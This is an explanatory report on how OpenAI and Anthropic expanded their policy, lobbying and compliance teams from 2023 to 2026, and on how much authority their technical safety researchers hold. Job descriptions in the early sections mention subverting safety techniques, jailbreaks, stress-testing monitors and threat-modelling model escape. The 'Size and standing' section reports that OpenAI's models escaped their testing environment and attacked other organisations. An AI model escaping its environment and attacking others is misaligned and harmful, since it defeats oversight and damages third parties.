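# Policy and compliance hiring and the authority of safety researchers at AI companies

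## The two groups of staff and how to tell them apart

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ some people to deal with governments and others to find out whether the models are dangerous. Since 2023, as legislators and officials began to write rules for the industry, the companies have hired many more people to deal with governments. Observers often conclude from this hiring that safety has gained influence inside the companies.

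The first two steps are easy to document. The conclusion needs separate evidence, because a company can hire more lawyers without giving its scientists more say over what it trains or releases. The conclusion could still be true. If a law requires a company to publish its test results, the people who run the tests can cite that law when a product manager wants to skip one. But a company can also set up offices and procedures that show obedience to a law without changing the decisions the law was meant to change, which sociologists of law call symbolic compliance.

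The first group consists of government affairs and compliance staff. Government affairs staff, who include lobbyists and public policy teams, deal with legislators and officials. Compliance staff, many of them lawyers, make sure the company meets its legal duties and can show that it does. The second group consists of technical safety researchers, the scientists and engineers who test models for danger, study their behaviour or build safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the fullest public records on both groups.

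### What they do all week

Job advertisements flatter the job, but they list duties and sometimes name a boss, which few other public documents do.

OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* and Anthropic's *External Affairs, US Federal* are advertisements for policy jobs, and neither lists testing models among the duties. The OpenAI job is in Washington and involves meetings, briefings and hearings. The person hired manages relationships with members of the House and Senate and their staff, prepares OpenAI's leaders to meet officials, and helps to shape policy documents. OpenAI wants at least eight years' experience and credibility with Republicans. The person Anthropic hires will run advocacy campaigns, cultivate Democrats in the House of Representatives, and report progress towards policy wins against measurable milestones. Candidates need ten years in policy work and a record of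 winning contested legislative fights, but they do not need deep expertise in each subject they handle.

Lawyers work on both lobbying and compliance. OpenAI's *Counsel, AI Policy* role is government affairs work. It involves reading bills and proposed regulations, working out how they would affect OpenAI, and helping the Global Affairs team develop its positions. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* leads the company's compliance with laws such as the European Union's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. A count of "legal hires" therefore mixes lobbying and compliance staff.

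Anthropic's listing for an *AI Compliance Officer* in Dublin gives the fullest description of compliance proper. The officer runs a set of controls, which are procedures that make a breach of the rules less likely or easier to catch. Each control must correspond to a specific legal obligation, and the officer tests the controls on a fixed schedule. The officer also logs Anthropic's dealings with regulators, prepares the company for audits and inspections, and trains colleagues in what the law requires. Familiarity with how companies develop AI systems is only a preferred qualification, and a non-technical background is acceptable. The officer reports to the Head of Integrity & Compliance and regularly briefs leadership and the board on material risks. This is more access to leadership and the board than many researchers have, but the officer's duties do not include stopping a model.

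Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a different job, in alignment, the work of making a model pursue what people intend. The researcher might train a language model to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well it does, or build tools to measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The team also contributes to the assessments that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. Anthropic conducts all the interviews in Python, a programming language, which would rule out many candidates for the Dublin job.

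OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role covers related problems, in preparation for a future in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI systems. The researcher stress-tests the monitors that check models for misbehaviour, searches records of real use for the worst cases, and tracks how far AI has automated the work of OpenAI's own technical staff. The researcher must also "secure buy-in from other staff" when necessary. Most jobs involve some of this, but a safety researcher who needs colleagues' agreement before a safeguard goes in has less authority than one who can insist on it.

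The technical posts pay more. Anthropic offers its alignment researchers $350,000 to $500,000 a year and its House lobbyist $265,000. OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 for the self-improvement post and $252,000 to $280,000 for the congressional one. The gap reflects how scarce machine-learning skills are and doesn't show which group has more influence over launch dates.

### Three questions for sorting people

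Job titles are poor guides to which group someone belongs to, since almost any job at these companies can have "safety" or "policy" in its title. It works better to ask what the person produces, whom they report to, and what they can stop.

The best single way to tell the two groups apart is by what they produce. Technical safety researchers produce measurements or safeguards that would be worth having even if no law required them. Compliance staff produce evidence that the company has met a legal duty. Government affairs staff draft policy positions, build relationships with policymakers, and sometimes get legislation amended.

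Two OpenAI documents show the difference between the groups even where the subject matter overlaps. The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it must do in response to the results. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, but OpenAI designed it to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law. The legal department decides which updates it needs and oversees them. Technical staff can also contribute, since the Head of Preparedness may propose changes, as may the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. Someone who spends the month improving a test for biological risk therefore belongs with the technical researchers, even if the result ends up in the legal document, while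 checking that the document contains what the law requires is compliance work.

A team's reporting line shows who sets its priorities and who first hears its unwelcome findings. It can change even when everyone keeps the same job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the team still exists and that the research leads on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risk, and on AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The advertisement for the self-improvement researcher, which was online in October, says the role is in Preparedness. That supports OpenAI's account, though a team can keep its name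 after its structure changes. On either account, nobody seems to have lost a job, so a headcount would not have shown any change.

Whether a person can halt a training run or block a release indicates how much power they have more than which group they belong to. The duties listed for Anthropic's compliance officer, OpenAI's congressional lead and the researchers at both companies include neither power. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies set out such powers in governance documents and give them to senior offices, and recruiters have little reason to mention them. Still, a person can meet every test of skill and output for a technical safety researcher and have no more formal power over a launch than a colleague who arranges Senate meetings.

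### Hard cases

Commentators misclassify OpenAI's AGI Readiness team more often than any other. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level. According to Quartz, the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. A CNBC story that NBC DFW also ran called it "another safety team" in its headline. The earlier team was Superalignment, which OpenAI had closed that May.

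Superalignment looked for technical ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. AGI Readiness mostly produced policy research and advice. OpenAI's spokesperson called Brundage's work policy research, and a sub-team of economists moved under the company's chief economist. The division wasn't strict, since at least one AGI Readiness member had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities. Policy research is still the right label, and it fits neither of the two groups of staff, because advising your own employer about the world is neither lobbying nor testing models. Counting AGI Readiness's closure as a loss of technical safety staff therefore overstates that loss. Brundage said when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and OpenAI may well have lost some candour with the closure.

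The Anthropic Institute doesn't fit into just one of the two groups. Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* reports that Anthropic brought three research teams together in the Institute in early 2026. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former Head of Policy, became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of the Institute. Sarah Heck, formerly Head of External Affairs, took over policy.

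The Frontier Red Team now reported to a man who until that week had run government affairs, but its product had not changed. It still measured what models could do, and Anthropic's advertisement for alignment researchers lists it among the teams they work with. When reporting line and product point to different groups, the product should decide which group a person is in, while the reporting line bears on how much influence they have. If the red team's warnings go through the head of an institute meant to tell the world what Anthropic has learned, they may reach the people who decide on a release faster or slower, and an announcement is not enough to tell which. The economists and the societal researchers belong with policy research.

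OpenAI's Strategic Futures team also does policy research, of the kind closest to government affairs. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would lead the team from 6 July and report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Its subjects include the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models), effects on employment, and relations between labs, governments and society. Although studying frontier risks sounds like safety research, the team produces analysis and argument under the chief strategy officer, and The Next Web mentions no power over any model. The work is not plain lobbying either, since OpenAI wants Ball to "pressure-test" its thinking and he has often criticised AI companies as well as governments.

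A technical role in OpenAI's safety department shows the same mixture. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes someone who works out how people might misuse a model, or how a model might escape control, and what tests and safeguards each danger would require. OpenAI calls this person a "central node" between technical, governance and policy perspectives. Much of the audience for this work is in policy, but engineers use the resulting threat model to design defences, so the job belongs with the technical researchers.

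That leaves the people who write safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the form comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, takes aviation and nuclear power as models and aspires to their level of rigour. Both companies include safety cases in the job descriptions of laboratory researchers. The people who write them look like compliance staff because they produce a document, but that document is only as strong as the experiments supporting it.

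Some of the staff are coordinators. Anthropic's *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London*, apparently from 2024, describes someone who works through the leads for alignment science, security, and trust and safety to turn research into working safeguards. The manager needs a strong technical background and a talent for "influencing without authority". Recruiters use that phrase for many kinds of management jobs, but it is also a fair summary of this one.

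Careers cross the line too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that they wrote after OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, give their own histories. Jasmine Wang had been an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and came back in 2025 to co-lead the safety cases programme. Anyone sorting by CV could put her in policy. Sorting by what she produced in 2025 puts her with technical safety. (OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*; the three deny wrongdoing.)

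Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the writer of a safety case has no formal power to stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by the journalist 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the people running the training must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of these leaders can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

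David Robinson held a similar position in the release process. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned, and in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, saying that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A company can need a person's report for every launch and still not slow down when that person thinks it should.

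### Size and standing

Even with everyone in the right group, "influence" can mean several things, and they do not rise and fall together.

Engadget reported that Anthropic was tripling the number of people on its Public Policy team in early 2026. Those are government affairs staff, so the increase isn't evidence about Anthropic's researchers.

For AI researchers, computing power is as important a part of the budget as salaries. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The team had a mission and well-known leaders, but it didn't have enough computing power for its experiments.

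Formal authority is power over decisions that a written rule gives to a named person or body. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal body of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Safety Advisory Group therefore has formal authority to advise on these decisions but not to make them.

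A person or group has effective authority when the company acts differently because of their judgment. Two OpenAI employees lacked this authority. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), they warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not doing enough about security. Executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and attacked other organisations. If the executives had responded to the warning by delaying the tests to fix the security, the two employees would have had effective authority, whatever their titles were.

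Standing is the weight that a group's judgement carries in company decisions, as distinct from the group's size. Outsiders can observe it through formal and effective authority, but neither gives a complete view. The written rules that grant formal authority are public but may go unused. Successful objections tend to leave no public trace, because a release delayed by two weeks on a researcher's advice looks the same from outside as one delayed by a software bug. Employees whom a company ignored or fired also have more reason to talk to reporters than those whose advice it followed. The public record of effective authority is therefore skewed towards failures.

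### Regulatory pressure, 2023 to 2026

Regulatory pressure means laws in force, bills under debate and government demands that could bind a company. It has not risen steadily. The US administration turned federal policy against AI safety rules in January 2025, then made some of the bluntest demands of 2026.

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
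- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government.
- 1 November 2023: Governments at a summit in Britain sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with its duties due to start in stages.
- 29 September 2024 (retreat): Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from large models.
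- 20 January 2025 (retreat): President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.
- 19 November 2025 (retreat): The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
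- 11 December 2025 (retreat): Trump signs an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, with the support of Anthropic, which had endorsed it.
- Early 2026: The Defense Department labels Anthropic a supply chain risk, Trump tells federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic sues, as Engadget reported.
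- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) publishes its Frontier Governance Framework in answer to the Californian and European rules.
- June 2026: The Trump administration forces Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules, and 42 state attorneys general investigate OpenAI, according to The Next Web.
- 26 June 2026: Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the administration wants to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.
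- September 2026: OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules and backs four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

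## How far policy, legal and compliance teams have grown, and why

OpenAI had three people working on public policy at the start of 2023. By June 2024 its government affairs team, which it calls global affairs, had 35 people, and OpenAI planned to have 50 by the end of that year. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* (2024) took these figures from the Financial Times, which got them from OpenAI. They are easier to use than the other evidence on growth because OpenAI dated them and counted the same team each time.

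### Counting people

The 35 people worked in at least eight countries: Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil, Britain and the United States, so the total doesn't give the size of OpenAI's Washington team. That team's growth is easier to follow through individual appointments. In November 2023 OpenAI hired Chan Park from Microsoft to lead policy for the US and Canada. Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House and Airbnb, joined in April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). OpenAI also took on Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, but he probably isn't one of the 35 because he lobbies through the law firm Hogan Lovells and team counts leave out people who aren't employees.

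In September 2026, OpenAI added three people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. Jessica Schumer, who came from Amazon and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, took the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan took state policy on cyber defence. Without the team's total size or the number of people who left, it is not possible to tell from these hires how fast the team grew.

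Anthropic has described the growth of its policy staff in multiples, without giving headcounts. In September 2025 it planned to double its staff in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, and in March 2026 it was tripling its policy team, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*. The two multiples can't be combined because they cover different groups. The Washington staff included people working on products and on trust and safety (the enforcement of rules on how customers use a model), while the later figure was for the policy department. Neither announcement included a starting figure, so the number of hires can't be calculated from them.

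Job advertisements are good evidence of what people do, but not of how many people do it. An advertisement may replace someone who has left, or it may bring in several people. A company that fills its posts quickly will advertise fewer vacancies at any one time than one that struggles to recruit. Counting the policy vacancies on a careers page each month would give a rough idea of the pace of recruitment, but not of the size of the team.

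Job advertisements matter most as evidence about compliance staff, because there is little other evidence. The posts described earlier, for a compliance officer in Dublin and a senior counsel for product compliance at OpenAI, show that the companies now have compliance roles tied to AI law. They don't show how the number of compliance staff changed between 2023 and 2026, so the growth of compliance teams is an inference from the existence of these roles, unlike the growth of government affairs teams, which is based on counts.

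Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, but the figures that reporters have taken from it cover the whole company, not its policy, legal and compliance teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a workforce of roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month. That average combines lawyers with machine-learning researchers who receive very large stock awards, so it can't be used to estimate the number of lawyers.

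A count of in-house lawyers would understate the legal work because outside firms do some of it. The first page of the S-1 lists four people at Anthropic who should receive copies of the filing and seven at the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What a lobbying filing records

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that employ people to lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports. These reports are the most regular evidence available on either company, but also the easiest to read too much into.

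In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) declared expenses of $1,560,000 and named seven lobbyists, three of them new. It also listed the new lobbyists' earlier government jobs. One had worked for the House Financial Services Committee, another had been the White House's liaison to the Senate, and the third had been a special assistant at the Defense Department before returning to a congressional office. Anthropic also listed the subjects of its lobbying and the bodies contacted, which were the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

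The report lists the same seven lobbyists three times, under computing, science and defence, so counting the entries gives 21. It gives only one spending total for the quarter, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic spent more on export controls or on children's online safety.

Most policy staff do not appear in the filings. An employee counts as a lobbyist under the Act only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Neither Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, nor her predecessor, Jack Clark, is among the seven, though Clark spent part of September 2025 visiting members of Congress with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The filings also omit analysts who write policy papers, compliance officers, and lawyers who don't lobby.

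Federal reports also don't cover lobbying of foreign or state governments. OpenAI's staff in Brussels and Singapore do not appear in them, and its three state hires will appear only if they also lobby the federal government. This matters because much of the legislation that would bind AI companies has come from the European Union, California and New York.

An outside lobbying firm has to register separately for each client, as Fierce Government Relations did for Anthropic, and report its income from that client. A company with its own lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, which should already include what it pays outside firms, so adding the two figures counts the same money twice. Counting only in-house staff, however, can understate a company's lobbying. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, Anthropic was paying the firm Aquia Group for federal lobbying from March 2023,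 a year before the registration for its own lobbyists took effect.

Political donations are also missing from the lobbying reports. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). That is about eleven times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

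### Lobbying money, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's lobbying spending started low, at a reported $340,000 in the first quarter of 2024, when Meta spent $7.6 million. Bloomberg Law put OpenAI's figure at 30% more than in the previous quarter, which implies roughly $260,000 for the last quarter of 2023.

The figures in the table come from Anthropic's filing, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

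| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| First half of 2026 | $3.53 million | $2.22 million |

Anthropic's first-quarter spending rose by 333% in a year, and OpenAI's rose by about 82%. (Axios reports 344% for Anthropic because it rounded the 2026 figure up to $1.6 million before dividing.) Over the first half, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled from the year before, and Anthropic's nearly tripled.

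Anthropic's lobbying spending began rising well before 2026. It spent $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025, almost three times its first-quarter figure, according to Legis1. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts its total for 2025 at $3.1 million. Anthropic passed that total in the first six months of 2026.

The published lobbying totals for the third quarter of 2026 combine Anthropic and OpenAI with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the American watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' spending at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from the same quarter of 2025. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian outlet 24 Orë, puts it at nearly $6 million. The higher figure may add outside firms' income to the companies'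 own totals, but that is a guess. 24 Orë reports that the quarter was a record for each company. Anthropic must therefore have spent more than the $1.97 million it spent in the second quarter, and OpenAI more than its $1.2 million, since those were also records.

These companies are still not large lobbyists by the standards of the technology industry. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Lobbying spending is also only a loose guide to headcount. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from four in-house lobbyists to seven (up 75%), while its spending rose 54%.

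### Growth as a share of the company

A company with 1,000 employees, ten of them in policy, has 1% of its staff in policy. If the company triples to 3,000 and the policy team triples to 30, the share is still 1%. The larger team can attend three times as many meetings, but it grew because the whole company grew, not because the company shifted its priorities towards policy.

Tripling is a plausible rate of growth for these companies. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently written in late 2023, reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 that year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. An Anthropic team that tripled in 2023 would have ended the year as a slightly smaller share of the company.

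OpenAI's policy team grew as a share of the company between the start of 2023 and mid-2024. At the start of 2023, it had three people out of about 375 employees, or 0.8%, based on counts from nearly the same date. By June 2024 it had 35 people. There is no equally good company total for that month, but 35 people would be only 0.8% of a company with about 4,400 employees. OpenAI reached roughly that size only in early 2026, when *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) gave a figure of about 4,500. The team's share in June 2024 can't have been above about 4.5%, which is 35 divided by the 770 people OpenAI already had in late 2023.

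Global affairs' growth since 2024 is less clear. OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. If global affairs had stopped at its target of 50, it would have been 1.1% of the company in March 2026 and would be 0.6% of a company of 8,000, a smaller share than in 2023. It has probably grown past 50, given the recent hires. But the 2024 figures can't support claims about OpenAI's priorities in 2026, though people still quote them for that purpose.

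The size of Anthropic's policy team is missing, so this comparison uses growth rates instead. Anthropic's total staff grew 5.6-fold in the 21 months to September 2026, which at a steady rate means it tripled about every 13 months. If the policy team tripled in less than 13 months, its share of the company rose, and if it took longer, its share fell. Axios' report of the plan to triple the team gave no completion date. The number of registered lobbyists provides a limited check. It rose 75%, from four to seven, over two quarters in which total staff would have grown about 64% at the steady rate. The difference is small, and a single recruit would change the result.

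Spending shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% on a year earlier, while its lobbying spending nearly tripled. Lobbying therefore fell from just over 0.2% of personnel expenses to 0.11%. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because stock awards account for most of the rise in personnel expenses. Still, lobbying spending can reach a record while becoming a smaller share of the company's spending.

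Dated counts of technical safety researchers are rarer, and the best-known one is disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 after several departures. If OpenAI had 770 staff when the 30 were there, they made up 3.9% of the company. The remaining 16 were at most 2.1%, and surely less, since the company was growing. By these counts, global affairs had more than twice as many people as AGI safety in mid-2024.

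This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kokotajlo counted only people working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI. A count that included everyone who tests current models for misuse or builds safeguards for them would be larger. Kokotajlo had also left the company that spring and become one of its critics. His estimate doesn't cover 2026 or Anthropic.

### Did regulation cause the hiring?

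OpenAI's early expansion looks like a response to legislation. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, the company put its global affairs staff in places where AI legislation was most advanced. In negotiations over the EU's AI Act, it argued that some of its models should not count as "high risk" and opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the huge body of text a model first learns from. It got only part of what it wanted, as the final Act covered OpenAI's most advanced models and let regulators see training data for high-risk systems in specific cases.

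The places on the list are also large markets or convenient bases. A company selling to hundreds of millions of people would want someone in India whether or not India was writing an AI law. OpenAI's own explanation at the time was as much about popularity as about legislation. David Robinson, then its head of policy planning, said that ChatGPT had 100 million users when the company had three people for public policy, and that senior figures would want to talk when there was "nobody who could pick up the phone". Some of the growth from three people to 35 happened because the team had been too small for a company of that size.

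The state hires of September 2026 are better evidence. Axios connects them to a wave of state bills and to Lehane's plan for "reverse federalism", in which several large states pass similar rules that together work as a national standard. OpenAI assigned two of the jobs to regions and the third to a subject on which states were under pressure to legislate. State legislation is probably the reason it organised the work this way.

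Anthropic gave several reasons. When Clark announced the Washington expansion in September 2025, he talked mostly about telling lawmakers how fast the technology was moving and how it would affect jobs. He also wanted Congress to require AI companies to disclose how they assess risk, and Anthropic had recently endorsed California's SB 53. By March 2026 the stated aims were export controls on advanced chips, a clear federal framework for AI, protection for households from higher energy bills, and transparency about models. Anthropic was asking for regulation in both cases, and companies hire lobbyists to campaign for laws they want as well as to prepare for laws they dislike.

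Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it places on military use of its models became public in early 2026. By then the company's quarterly lobbying had almost tripled and it had announced the doubling in Washington, so the dispute can't have started the expansion, though it very likely contributed. The company's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among its subjects, and one of the three new lobbyists had recently worked at the department. The tripling of the policy team also dates from those months.

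Anthropic had long lobbied for export controls on advanced chips, which would restrict chipmakers and foreign buyers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which gave the company an urgent reason to negotiate with the government. Anthropic did lobby the Commerce and Treasury Departments in the second quarter. But the controls came in the last month of that quarter, so they can explain only part of the quarter's lobbying spending and none of the hiring plan announced in March.

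Anthropic's first-quarter report lists about sixteen subjects. Perhaps three concern rules for how AI companies must treat the public: one on AI legislation and standards, one on a bill about children's safety online and one on users' wellbeing. Three are about export controls. Others cover energy and permits for data centres, defence contracts, health care, employment, and the budgets of agencies such as the Census Bureau. The report from the third quarter of 2025 was similar, since Legis1 picked out funding for the US standards agency and faster permits for data centres. The list doesn't show how much effort went into each subject, and one difficult bill can take more work than the other fifteen entries together. Even so, this is how a large company with many interests lobbies, and much of the list would surprise someone who had only heard that Anthropic was hiring because of safety legislation.

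In the first half of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on subjects even further from safety rules, namely copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Copyright matters to both companies because authors and publishers have sued them over training data, which is a reason to hire litigators as well as lobbyists. Antitrust has also been an issue since at least 2024, when PYMNTS noted possible investigations of OpenAI and other AI firms. The AI labs were lobbying on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Semafor headline.

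New AI rules don't seem to be the main cause of the rise in lobbying, because other companies that face the same rules didn't show a similar increase. Google and Microsoft spent totals of about $6.5 million and $5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no, much as in previous years. Spending by Nvidia and AMD, which have a great deal at stake in export controls, also held steady in the first quarter. This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were building the kind of Washington operation that older companies already had. The lobbyists and political experts quoted in the Financial Times report attributed the increase both to more political fights and to the industry's efforts to establish a more permanent presence.

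The comparison isn't decisive, because an established company such as Google can move its existing lobbyists onto AI without spending more in total. There are signs that this happened. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The firms' earnings from AI work in the fourth quarter were 38% higher than a year before. OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly any lobbyists to reassign, so they had to bring in new people.

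Legal and compliance hiring has partly different causes. Companies hire compliance staff with duties under AI law almost entirely because of regulation. Other legal and compliance work comes from listing on the stock market, so hiring for it is not evidence of AI regulation. A listed company needs people to oversee its accounts, its disclosures and its employees' share dealing, whatever it sells. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Its plans also involve five classes of common stock with different voting rights and a trust that can elect most of the board, which require legal work too.

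Government pressure, broadly defined, is the best single explanation for the growth of the policy teams, especially for OpenAI's state hires and its work on the AI Act. Rules about the safety of AI models explain only some of the hiring, probably more at the state and European level than in Washington, where the largest recorded increases in lobbying came after the federal government turned against such rules in January 2025. Arguments over defence contracts and export controls explain at least as much of Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 as safety bills do. Both companies also grew so fast that their policy teams would have expanded a good deal even without legislators' interest.

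## What laws and government agreements require of safety staff

Safety rules explain only some of the hiring of lawyers and lobbyists, but they could still strengthen technical safety researchers, most directly by requiring companies to give them money, independence or a say in what the company trains and releases. The four texts that matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord of September 2026. None of them gives a researcher the power to stop a model. Only the EU Code has rules on the resources and independence of safety staff, and the two state laws mostly require documents.

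### California and New York

The core of SB 53 is California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessors and the risks of using a model internally.

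Two of the ten subjects relate to who makes decisions. The first is the review of risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. Someone must therefore review the test results before a launch, but the company chooses who does so, whether the people who ran the tests take part, and what happens if they object. The second is the "internal governance practices" that make sure the company follows its own processes. Either a compliance department or a committee of scientists could satisfy this requirement. The section does not cover staff numbers, budgets or computing power for safety work, or the decision whether to train a model.

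According to a California State Assembly document, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Under that interpretation, a company could comply by publishing and following a framework in which the chief executive decides every launch after reading a memo.

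The reporting duties help researchers more, though indirectly. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A company can't do this for long without people who know how to test models. The law therefore creates steady demand for researchers' work, which helps when a manager asks whether the testing team is necessary. However, it sets no minimum for the quality or length of the tests.

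*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and called it "foundational but limited". The score depends on the choice of principles, but the analysis is right that the law relies mainly on disclosure.

Under SB 53, employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue, ask for a court order and recover their legal fees if they win, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Once the employee has made an initial showing, the burden of proof shifts to the company. These protections let a researcher report a danger at less personal risk, but they don't require the company to agree with the report.

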